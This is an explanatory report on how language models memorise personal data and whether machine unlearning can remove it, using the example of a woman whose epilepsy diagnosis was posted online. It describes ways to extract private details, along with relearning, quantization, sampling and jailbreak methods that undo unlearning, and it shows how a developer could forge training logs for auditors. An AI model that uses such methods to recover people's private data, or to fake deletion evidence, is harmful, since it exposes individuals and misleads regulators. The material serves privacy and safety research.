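Repetition had a large effect. When the prompt contained most of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller collection identified the missing details with nearly 100 per cent accuracy after only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained just the name, so someone who already knows a lot about a person may be able to extract more than a stranger. Memorisation also varied with the type of detail, and a model could memorise one fact from a biography and miss another.

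The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. Models trained on the larger collection memorised less for a given number of copies. The finished model had not memorised passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when the passages appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

Models trained on reworded versions of a biography could also supply its details. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-weight model was better at supplying them from the name alone after training on rewordings than after training on identical copies. If other websites summarised the newspaper article about Ines, her dispute might be easier to extract than her forum post. A developer that removed only exact duplicates before training would leave those summaries in. A test that checks only for word-for-word copying might also miss the dispute.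 *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict what a model will reveal in response to ordinary questions.

In one test on the planted chats, researchers gave the model a description of a user and ten possible usernames. Its best result was choosing the right one 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance, for chats repeated 64 times. The result is weak, but it suggests that posting under a username, as Ines did, offers incomplete protection.

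The evidence on rarity is less clear. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites earlier work in which models were more likely to memorise rare sequences word for word. In *Hubble*, however, texts that appeared once were the hardest to recover, and passages from popular and unpopular books gave similar results. Both findings could be right if unusual wording and number of copies have separate effects. For example, general patterns do not help a model predict a random identity number, so it can predict the number well only by memorising it, but the number may still have to appear several times in the training data.

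*Hubble* did not measure fine-tuning. Its results on timing suggest that personal details in fine-tuning data could be at particular risk because fine-tuning comes last, but Wei and colleagues note that memorisation works differently at that stage. The memorisation rates in *Hubble* also can't be applied directly to commercial models, which often have more weights, increasing memorisation, and train on far more text, reducing it.

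### Membership inference on large training sets

The planted biographies also allowed a fair test of membership inference. Wei and colleagues tried four methods on the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen biography from the training data above a randomly chosen one they had left out. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Copies in the training data | Range of scores |
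|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.57 |
| 4 | 0.63–0.69 |
| 16 | 0.87–0.90 |
| 64 | 0.995–1.00 |

The methods were barely better than chance for a biography that appeared once. An older benchmark had made the task look easier because it compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff. Clues about dates, which random selection removes, were enough to tell the two groups apart whether or not the model had memorised anything.

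If the company had deleted its training data, Ines could not reliably use membership inference to find out whether her single forum post had been in it. Even a reliable positive result would show only that the model had trained on the post, not whether anyone could extract her diagnosis from the model.

### Names, contact details and false statements

Contact details are easier to check than most facts about people, but testers still have to separate real ones from invented ones, because a model asked for an email address will almost always write something that looks like one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested the open model GPT-J-6B with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject were left blank. The researchers counted only addresses that appeared in a set of emails from the energy company Enron, which was part of the model's training data. Across 5,000 attempts, the replies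 contained an average of 374 different addresses from that set.

Staufer looked at wider biographical facts about 200 people, 100 of them well known and 100 less so. The 15 models had between 410 million and 70 billion weights. The test covered occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship. For each fact, Staufer put the true value and 100 false ones into up to 11 differently worded sentences and checked which value the model found most likely. A name can itself suggest a nationality, so the score also takes account of similar-looking names. With the settings in the study it reduces to

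s(h, v) = average of NLL(h̃, v) − NLL(h, v)

where NLL is the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, h is the person's name, h̃ is a scrambled version of it and v is the value under test. A high score means that the model finds the statement much more likely about this name than about names that merely resemble it.

Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8 per cent of the facts about well-known people and 22.4 per cent of those about the others, under a strict count that required the true value to come first in every wording. When one successful wording was enough, the figure for well-known people rose above 80 per cent. The lenient count seems closer to the legal question, since someone looking for information can try several wordings.

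Larger models generally held the facts they had memorised more firmly, but the 70-billion-weight version of Llama scored 18.7 per cent on the less-known people, lower than the 8-billion version. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions raised the rates for every property except gender. Adding other true facts about the person lowered the rates, unlike in *Hubble*, possibly because the extra facts in *Hubble* repeated the wording of the training text and Staufer's did not.

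Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the method for commercial chatbots in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* They asked eight models about 50 kinds of personal detail for 100 famous people and 100 invented ones. Most models gave much more consistent answers about the famous people, which suggests that the method picks up more than random guessing. But consistent answers were often wrong. For example, many models repeatedly described people as ambidextrous or gave "+1" as their phone number. Even for famous people, often fewer than one in five answers about medical conditions were correct.

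The researchers then let 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names. It was at least 60 per cent accurate on 11 of the 50 kinds of detail, including hair colour, languages and sexual orientation. This does not show that GPT-4o had memorised facts about these people, because a guess based on what is common in a population, or on the likely origin of a name, would often be right about such details. Staufer and Morehouse point out that the model also identified less common traits, such as blue eyes, but blue eyes are more common in parts of Europe than worldwide. The tool also gave the model the first two letters of each true answer, mixed with random pairs of letters, and "bl" makes "blue" easier to guess. The researchers corrected for the model's answers about an unnamed person, but this may not remove the whole effect.

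Models can also infer facts about people from text in their prompts. Staufer cites a study in which large models deduced traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85 per cent accuracy. If a user pasted Ines's old posts into a chatbot, it might correctly infer that she has epilepsy even if its training data contained nothing about her. A correct statement about her could therefore come from memorisation, inference or chance.

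None of these experiments measures how often a model reveals a fact that a real private person posted online only once. All 200 people in Staufer's study have entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and the details that GPT-4o got right about ordinary people were mostly easy to guess. The closest stand-in for Ines's forum post is a *Hubble* biography that appeared once in the training data of a fairly small model.

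The company could adapt Staufer's method to Ines by comparing how likely its model is to produce "epilepsy" rather than other illnesses after her name and after similar names. It would first need to know that she has epilepsy, so if it had not kept her forum post, Ines would have to tell it again to find out whether the model had memorised this.

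## What deleting a person's data from a model would mean formally

A company that agrees to remove Ines's forum post from its model needs to know when it has succeeded. Computer scientists usually consider machine unlearning successful if the model ends up as it would have been if the developer had trained it from the start without the post.

### Definitions based on retraining

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sets out the standard definitions. Let D be the whole training set and F the forget set, the precisely specified data whose influence the developer has to remove. D ∖ F is everything in D except F. Train(D) is the model trained on D, and Unlearn(Train(D), F) is the same model after the removal.

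Training involves chance. The weights start at random values and software shuffles the text, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The definitions therefore compare probability distributions, which cover all the models a procedure could produce and how likely each one is. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical:

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D ∖ F)

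Xu, Du and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) that giving the same answers to a limited set of prompts is not enough.

Approximate unlearning allows some difference:

Dist(Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(D ∖ F)) ≤ τ

Dist measures the distance between the two distributions, and τ (tau) is the largest distance allowed. Researchers can measure distance in the weights or in the models' behaviour. The choice matters to Ines because a measure averaged over a million varied questions would barely change if the model still answered one question about her epilepsy.

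A widely used version borrows its measure from differential privacy. For every set A of possible models, it requires

P(unlearned model is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in A) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. P stands for probability and e is the constant 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

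Suppose A contains every model that names epilepsy in most of its answers about Ines, and retraining without her post would produce such a model 2 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the unlearning procedure may produce one at most 2.2 per cent of the time. With ε = 3 and the same δ, the limit is about 40 per cent, so a claim of (ε, δ) unlearning means little unless it states the values of ε and δ.

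### Splitting the data to make retraining cheaper

Retraining without F meets all these definitions, but it is very expensive for a large model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper form of exact unlearning called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It has five steps:

1. The developer splits the training data at random into S separate parts, or shards.
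2. It trains a separate model on each part, and the models exchange no information.
3. Within each part, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, it runs all S models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete a document, it retrains only the model whose part contained that document, starting from the last copy saved before the document's slice.

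With 20 equal parts, deleting one document costs about a twentieth of full training, or less if a saved copy lets the developer skip the early slices. If k requests each concern one document and fall on the parts at random, the expected number of parts to retrain is

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

where (1 − 1/S)ᵏ is the chance that a particular part escapes all k requests. The table gives the cost for S = 20 as a share of one full training run, ignoring the savings from slices.

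| Requests | Parts affected | Cost if handled together | Cost if handled one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 300% |

The GDPR's one-month deadline would let a developer collect requests and handle them together. But handling 60 requests together would save only about 5 per cent compared with retraining everything once, and a service with millions of users could easily receive that many in a month.

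Splitting the data into more parts reduces the amount of retraining. With 1,000 parts, 60 requests would affect about 58 of them, or 6 per cent of the data, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 parts, even on simple tasks.

"Machine Unlearning" also reports tests with the training data split into 20 parts of 50 slices each. On a simple task using shopping records, SISA handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public data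 reduced this kind of loss in another test, but this helps only if nobody asks for their data to be removed from the public set.

The earlier example also assumes that each request affects only one part. Ines's data could be in many parts, because the collection may contain her forum post, the newspaper article, and other pages that quote or summarise them. If ten documents about her were spread at random across 20 parts, her request alone would require retraining about eight parts, which would take about 40 per cent of the computation needed for full training.

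The developer could avoid this by putting everything about Ines in one part, but it would have to know before training which documents concern her. Sorting the collection by person would mean identifying people the developer otherwise has no need to identify, which is hard to reconcile with data minimisation. Sorting also wouldn't work for a document about several people, such as the article about Ines and her former employer.

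Developers of frontier models, the most capable models available, normally train a single model on the whole collection. If they trained twenty isolated models instead, each would see only a twentieth of the text, and the operator would have to run all of them for every reply. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for removing memorised data, notes that using fewer parts reduces the training and storage burden but makes each deletion more expensive. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers cannot convert an existing model to this design, and that such methods are very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

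The experimental language model *FlexOlmo* uses a related design. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on public web text, kept its weights fixed, and trained a separate module on each of several other datasets, such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. A router selects which modules process each fragment of text. The operator can remove a module, and with it the influence of its dataset, without retraining. The largest version had 37 billion weights. Across 31 tasks, adding modules improved results by an average of 41 per cent over the public model alone.

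This design deletes data one whole dataset at a time. If Ines's forum had its own module, the operator could remove her post at once only by removing everyone else's posts too. It could instead retrain that module without her post, which would take less compute than retraining the whole model. Neither step would affect a copy of the newspaper article in the public web text.

### The difference between a document and a fact

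Even a perfect retraining might not give Ines what she wants, because the right to erasure concerns information about her rather than the list of documents used in the formal definitions.

Suppose the company puts her forum post and the newspaper article in F and retrains. If another forum member quoted the post in a reply, the new model can still learn about her epilepsy from the reply. Yoon and colleagues think a correctly unlearned model should still be able to state a fact that appears in the remaining data, provided the developer is allowed to use those data.

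To put every document about Ines in F, the company would first have to find them. A search for her name would miss a colleague's blog post about "our physiotherapist who had a seizure at work". The company would also have to decide whether to delete the whole newspaper article or only the sentences about her. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs, where a request might cover only portraits of the person, or also family pictures and shots in which they appear in the background.

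A model can also produce a fact that no remaining document contains. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer removes every document containing a telephone number, but the model still generates the number from general patterns in other numbers. Retraining wouldn't stop the model from inferring Ines's epilepsy from details in a user's prompt either.

In other cases, unlearning removes more than the law covers. Ines's post might have helped the model learn about the side effects of a drug. Exact unlearning would remove that contribution too, although a general fact about a drug is not personal data. Yoon and colleagues also point out that a retrained model may invent an answer because it no longer has the evidence. It might then attribute a different illness to Ines, giving her a new reason to complain.

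How much this mismatch matters depends on what Ines objects to. If she objects to the company using her post without a valid legal ground, retraining without the post resolves her objection, even if the model can still guess her diagnosis. If she objects to strangers learning about her epilepsy, retraining may not be enough, and an output filter might help her more. Whether the law requires a company to retrain is a separate question.

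### What would count as proof

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove unlearning by inspecting a model's weights, because the same weights can result from training with or without a particular record. Each training step uses the average effect of a batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost exactly the same average effect. They compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose were used.

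A training log doesn't prove that a developer retrained a model without Ines's post, because a dishonest developer could alter the log from the original training. The log records the weights and the batch used at each step. An auditor can repeat a step and check that the result matches the next set of weights, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. But the developer could find each batch that contains Ines's post, replace it in the log with another batch that has nearly the same effect, and present the altered log as evidence of retraining without having changed the weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and showed that it was possible for standard models and datasets.

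Later work suggests that auditors could detect the known forgeries. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated training steps for several types of network on tables, images and text to measure the normal rounding differences. The errors from forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues mathematically that batches that could pass as replacements make up a vanishingly small share of all possible batches. It also suggests that auditors could run statistical tests on the batches in a log.

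These results make a log better evidence, but the auditor still needs the log because the weights alone are not sufficient. If a model has 70 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, one saved copy fills 140 gigabytes and a log with 100,000 copies fills 14 petabytes. Repeating every step would take about as much computation as training the model. If Ines's post appeared in only one batch, the developer would have to forge only one step, and an auditor who repeated a random 1 per cent of the steps would have a 1 per cent chance of checking that step.

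The formal definitions are also hard to test directly. Exact unlearning is defined over all the models a procedure could produce, but an auditor usually has only one, which is not enough to check whether the definition is met. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on a retrained reference as "generally not auditable". It instead proposes a statistical test of independence on a model's outputs, and shows that passing this test can imply approximate unlearning if the model remains useful.

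Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can show only that it ran a suitable procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure. For SISA, Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that authorities could inspect the code, although this assumes that the developer ran the code it disclosed. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known kinds of forging.

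Proving that unlearning failed is easier than proving that it worked, because a model that still reproduces a long, distinctive passage found only in Ines's post is almost certainly still influenced by that post.

### Models that learn from earlier versions

The definitions describe one training run that ends with one model, but companies often make the next version by continuing to train an existing model. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Short paper*, describe the result as a branching graph in which each model depends on its predecessors and all their training data. A deletion request for one model therefore also affects every model descended from it.

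Suppose the company used Ines's post to train version 1, then built versions 2 to 5, each from the one before. Removing the post from the collection before training version 6 would not achieve exact unlearning if version 6 starts from the weights of version 5. The company would have to return to the weights it had before it trained on the post and repeat all the later training without the post. If it had not saved those weights, it would have to start from the beginning.

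The problem is worse if the company trains new versions on text that an earlier version wrote. That text may repeat or reflect Ines's post, but a forget set containing only the original post would not include the generated text. Other organisations may also have built models from version 1. Graßhoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark" when nobody can properly trace them, and note that companies often know little about others more than one step away in the supply chain.

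Unlearning can also help expose the deleted data if someone has kept an old version of the model. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers compared a model before and after unlearning and reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. The risk applies to exact unlearning too, because the difference between the two models reflects what the developer removed. Once the company published a corrected version, anyone who had downloaded version 1 could compare the two to try to work out what Ines had wanted removed.

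### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Researchers now also use "unlearning" for methods that don't try to match a retrained model. These include training a model to refuse certain questions, making particular answers less likely, replacing one fact with another, and adding filters outside the model. Yoon and colleagues argue that the word should mean only deleting a precisely specified dataset, judged by comparison with retraining.

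Their main reason is that the other goals depend on policy choices. An instruction to "forget Stephen King" could refer to his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film versions. The training data doesn't determine which of these the developer should remove. A forget set specifies exactly which data to remove, and retraining without that data gives a definite standard.

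They also argue that the loose usage distorts testing. Many tests count a failure to give the original answer as success, so a model that refuses every question can score perfectly, even though a model retrained without the data might answer some of those questions from other sources. A model can also stop repeating its training examples while keeping a skill it learned from them. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer that trains a model on mathematical reasoning data without permission. If the developer blocks the original problems but the model keeps its improved ability, the data still influence it.

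In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) say that unlearning for privacy or copyright should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained only on the remaining data. They see no strict need for the result to be independent of the removed data when the purpose is to correct errors from biased or corrupted data.

There is also a good case for the broader usage, because many people who ask for deletion mainly want a system to stop revealing something. Suppression can achieve this without the original training data and without retraining the model. Bogen and colleagues doubt that suppression is unlearning, but they point to a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice on the "right to be forgotten". The ruling required Google to keep certain links out of search results in the EU but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

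Xu and colleagues use the term even more broadly, because removing Ines's post from the weights would not remove her diagnosis from document stores or saved conversation memories. They want "system-level unlearning" to apply to every component a request covers and to include checks that the information does not return after later updates.

Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as a general term if authors qualified it, as in "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning", and tied each qualified term to an explicit guarantee. This compromise would suit Ines, who wants her post out of the training data and also wants the chatbot to stop mentioning her epilepsy. If the company wrote only that it had "unlearned" her data, she could not tell whether it had retrained the model or added a filter. She would need to know which documents it had removed, from which model versions, and whether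 it had tested what the model still says about her.

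## Tests of unlearning methods on language models

Retraining without Ines's forum post would give the company a clear result, but in *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) consider even partial retraining too expensive for models with billions of weights. Most researchers therefore try to change the finished model. They train it further for a short time with a different objective, using the forget set and usually a retain set, a sample of other data whose effects should stay.

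### How the main methods change a model

Xu and colleagues give a general objective that covers most of these methods. In simplified form it is

J(w) = a × U(w) + b × R(w) + c × D(w, w₀)

and training changes the weights w to make J small. U is the removal term, which differs from method to method. R is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, and D penalises weights that move far from their original values w₀. The numbers a, b and c set the balance, and some methods leave out R or D.

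Gradient ascent uses U(w) = −E(w), where E is the prediction error on the forget set. Lowering U raises the error, so each step has a plus sign where ordinary training has a minus:

w ← w + η∇E(w)

The error has no upper limit, and if the developer keeps raising it for too long, the model stops producing sensible text about anything. A common variant, gradient difference, minimises −E(w) + R(w), so normal training on the retain set counteracts some of the damage.

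Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each answer in the forget set as one that the model should rank low. Let r be the answer's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the original model. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. This also lowers the probability of the answer, but the push weakens as r falls. With β = 1, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability gets only about 2 per cent of the push that gradient ascent would give it. Lizzo and Heck report that NPO collapses much more slowly than gradient ascent.

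Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations instead of answers. As Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, it pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values. If h(x) stands for the current activations for a text x, h₀(x) for the original ones, v for a fixed random vector and b for the balance between the two aims, the method minimises

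average of ‖h(x) − v‖² over the forget set + b × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Fact editing replaces one answer with another. In its simplest form, it minimises −log P(new answer | question) plus a penalty for changing other answers. The company would have to choose the new answer about Ines. "Ines Verhoeven has no illness" would be a false statement about her health and would breach the accuracy principle. Training the model to answer "I don't know" avoids the falsehood, but Yoon and colleagues class that as refusal.

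To use any of these methods, the company needs an example of what it wants to remove. It would have to write down that Ines has epilepsy in order to train the model not to reveal it.

### What TOFU, MUSE and RWKU measure

TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can easily train a reference model without the ones to be removed. According to Yoon and colleagues, the original TOFU score compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model favour true answers over false ones, and tests whether the two sets of results differ statistically. Some later studies dropped the reference model and counted only how often the unlearned model failed to give the original answer.

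MUSE uses the Harry Potter books and 889 BBC news articles. It tests whether the unlearned model still continues passages word for word, whether it answers questions about their content, and whether membership inference can detect them. It also measures what the model retains and how well it performs with larger forget sets and repeated requests. MUSE includes a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point out that only the membership inference test compares the unlearned model directly with the retrained one. The other two removal tests always score less overlap with the original text as better.

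RWKU tests whether unlearning methods remove real-world knowledge that a model acquired in ordinary training. It uses many kinds of prompt, including some designed to bypass the unlearning, but has no retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues therefore regard it as a test of suppression.

Results in Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), *BLADE*, show how much the comparison matters. They tested existing methods and their own method, BLADE, on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. BLADE makes the model uncertain about forget-set text, stops once the model is uncertain enough, and repairs the retained knowledge before each removal step. The table shows some of the results after removal of 10 per cent of the TOFU authors.

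| Model | Retained ability | Probability of original answer | Word overlap with original answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 | 0.617 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| RMU | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.322 | 0.691 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

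The combined score is the harmonic mean of retained ability, one minus the probability and one minus the overlap. The retrained model still shares many words with the original answers, because an answer about an author's birthplace will repeat the author's name and the wording of the question even if the city is wrong. A refusal shares almost none. Suppose a model had the same retained ability as the retrained one but refused every question about the removed authors, so that its probability and overlap were both zero. Its combined score would be

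3 / (1/0.591 + 1/1 + 1/1) ≈ 0.81

which is better than the retrained model's 0.68. Measures of retained ability penalise a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses only questions about Ines.

RMU matched retraining best in this table, with all three measurements close to those of the retrained model. BLADE scored higher because it suppressed more, which may be what Ines wants but is weaker evidence that her post no longer influences the model. RMU'sNATCH is only in the averages, so its results could still differ from the retrained model's for individual people.

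### Rephrased questions and hidden answers

Yoon and colleagues report that rewording a question, translating it or adding a jailbreak prompt is often enough to bring back supposedly forgotten content. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes a simpler weakness that Scholten and colleagues found in 2025. Most tests record only the model's most likely answer, but most of the unlearned knowledge can reappear if the tester draws answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. As with extraction in general, a single answer can make a model look safer than it is. Newer methods do better on some of these tests. For example, BLADE resisted jailbreak prompts better than the other methods at every size of forget set on TOFU.

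In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to a request like Ines's. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights until the models reproduced every detail. They then used five methods to remove one kind of detail about a few of the people. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows the unlearning method, the questions and the answer format, but not the details themselves.

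After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, the 7-billion-parameter model produced nonsense when asked for the removed postcodes and got a perfect forgetting score. But the researchers could still recover up to 97 per cent of the postcode information from the probabilities the model gave to letters and digits. The training had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where they were as easy to identify as they would have been at the top. A model retrained without the removed details showed no such pattern.

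Training the model to answer "I don't know" hid even less information. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, the score for birth years fell from 0.82 to 0.03 when the researchers made the model choose a valid year. NPO left less information to recover. Its forgetting scores started lower but changed little under the same kind of test. A wider search for postcodes and insurance numbers still produced answers closer to the correct values than random guessing did.

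The 97 per cent score comes from a test of only five people's postcodes and measures the share of characters that matched, not the share of postcodes recovered in full. Postcodes are also unusually easy to search for because they have a fixed format. An auditor looking for Ines's epilepsy could compare a list of illnesses in much the same way, but there is no such list for a fact like the reason for her dispute with her employer. Hu and colleagues consider their recovery methods simple and expect better ones to recover more.

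### Further training can restore removed facts

Developers often continue to train a model after release, and anyone who downloads open weights can do the same. In 2024 Deeb and Roger tested how further training affects unlearning. They used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from a model, trained it again on some of them, and checked whether the others came back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that they found more than 88 per cent recovery for the best methods of the time. Since the other facts were not in the new training data, the model must have retained much of that information.

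Later studies found that training on unrelated data can also restore what a model has unlearned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a test in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. The study that reported this test concluded that existing unlearning methods are about as fragile as ordinary safety training.

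Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, asked which harmless data are most likely to undo the removal. Using TOFU, they removed ten authors from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, then tried to bring back the authors' full names with two kinds of further training. One used questions about other details of the removed authors, such as their birthplaces. The other used questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same sentence form as the removed questions.

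With all three unlearning methods, questions about different authors restored the removed names more effectively than questions about the removed authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored the names in only a few updates, while those about the removed authors had no effect, even though some contained the authors' names. The researchers also reran an earlier benchmark in which recovery had been attributed to similarity of topic, giving every dataset the same number of training steps and recording its highest recovery. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text then did about as well as text about Harry Potter.

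If a company removed "Ines Verhoeven is a physiotherapist who has epilepsy" from its model and later updated the model by training it on thousands of similar sentences about other people, it could bring her diagnosis back without using any data about her. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that rewording the forget set in many different ways before removing it partly solves this problem. The rewording made recovery harder, sped up the forgetting and did less damage to the rest of the model.

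*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested on a model with 7 billion weights resisted further training on related documents. Its method stores the removal as a set of changes to the weights, which a company that controls its own weights can add again after each update with little computation. The company would have to keep those changes and test every new version. This would not work once the weights were public, because the company could not reapply the changes to other people's copies.

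The importance of these results depends on how the company releases its model. Someone with the weights can retrain the model and read its full probabilities, which a stranger using a chatbot through its website cannot do. That stranger may therefore be unable to recover a well-suppressed diagnosis. The EDPB's test for anonymity covers both kinds of access.

### Compression to lower precision

Companies often compress a model before release by storing each weight in fewer bits. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) shows that if most changes are smaller than half the gap between values, the compressed model is likely to reproduce the removed text about as well as the model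 did before unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues first showed in 2024 that compression could partly restore removed knowledge. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. On the TOFU benchmark, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set to 2.8 per cent, but 4-bit compression raised it to 26.2 per cent. With gradient difference, compression raised it from 0.8 to 15.1 per cent. Compression hardly changed accuracy on the retained questions, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the problem. Khan and Sohel's own method stayed below 5 per cent on the forget set after compression, but its accuracy on the retained questions was also below 5 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for gradient ascent.

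These figures may not hold for every compressed model, for two reasons. First, Khan and Sohel trained a small set of extra weights, known as an adapter, on top of a fixed model and simulated compressing the adapter. When they merged the adapter into the model before 4-bit compression, as a company might, the removed content did not return. Second, their 8-bit test may have been faulty, because accuracy on the forget set was zero for every method, even those that had left it at about 60 per cent before compression. Khan and Sohel cite these zeros as evidence that 8-bit compression is harmless.

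Other recent results are less alarming. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered few details about the people they had invented for their tests. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits for its method, though 4-bit compression somewhat reduced the model's general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested another method on MUSE and found that 4-bit compression raised the score for knowledge of the removed news articles from 19.4 to 28.8 but lowered the score for the removed books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that altering only about 0.1 per cent of the weights made removal more resistant to compression. A developer can therefore design removal to withstand compression, and can easily test the compressed version before release. Further training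 is harder to guard against because the developer does not know what training will follow.

### Side effects

The damage is clearest with gradient ascent. In the TOFU tests by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, the model's score for retained ability was 0.596 after 1 per cent of the fictional authors were removed, 0.008 after 5 per cent and zero after 10 per cent. Most newer methods avoid this collapse, but the model still loses some ability. In tests on personal details, Hu and colleagues also found that the settings that best resisted recovery of the removed information often did the most harm to the rest of the model.

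Unlearning one person's data can also damage what a model knows about other people. In MUSE's news test, the removed and retained articles share a source and much of their vocabulary. The retrained model scored 0.552 on the retained articles, while NPO scored 0.435 and gradient difference 0.269. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a related problem in which words from the forget set become triggers that worsen the model's answers to harmless questions containing them. If the company removed Ines's diagnosis, the model might become less reliable about epilepsy or about other physiotherapists in Ghent, who could then have their own complaint about accuracy.

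Repeated requests add to the damage. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared BLADE with PDU, the best existing method on the MUSE news test. PDU's combined score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two successive removals, and to 0.005 when a single removal was four times as large. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through four removals, but a provider with millions of users could receive four requests in an hour. The provider could group requests into monthly batches, but this would make each forget set larger.

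Unlearning can reveal information about the deleted data. Earlier studies reconstructed removed data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that companies usually replace the old model, so an attacker may have only the new one. They showed in tests on four standard image datasets that the new model can be enough to work out which category of images a developer had removed, in some cases without any training data.

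These were image classifiers, and a whole category is much larger than one person's data, so the result may not apply to Ines's case. But heavy suppression could leave a similar trace in a language model. In the TOFU table above, BLADE gives the original answers a far lower probability than the retrained model does. If a chatbot's answers about Ines Verhoeven were much less certain than its answers about invented people with similar names, an observer might guess that she had asked for deletion.

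### Methods that are harder to reverse

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model that behaves as if it had unlearned something has actually lost it. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. Matching outputs therefore do not prove that the weights no longer contain what the developer wanted to remove.

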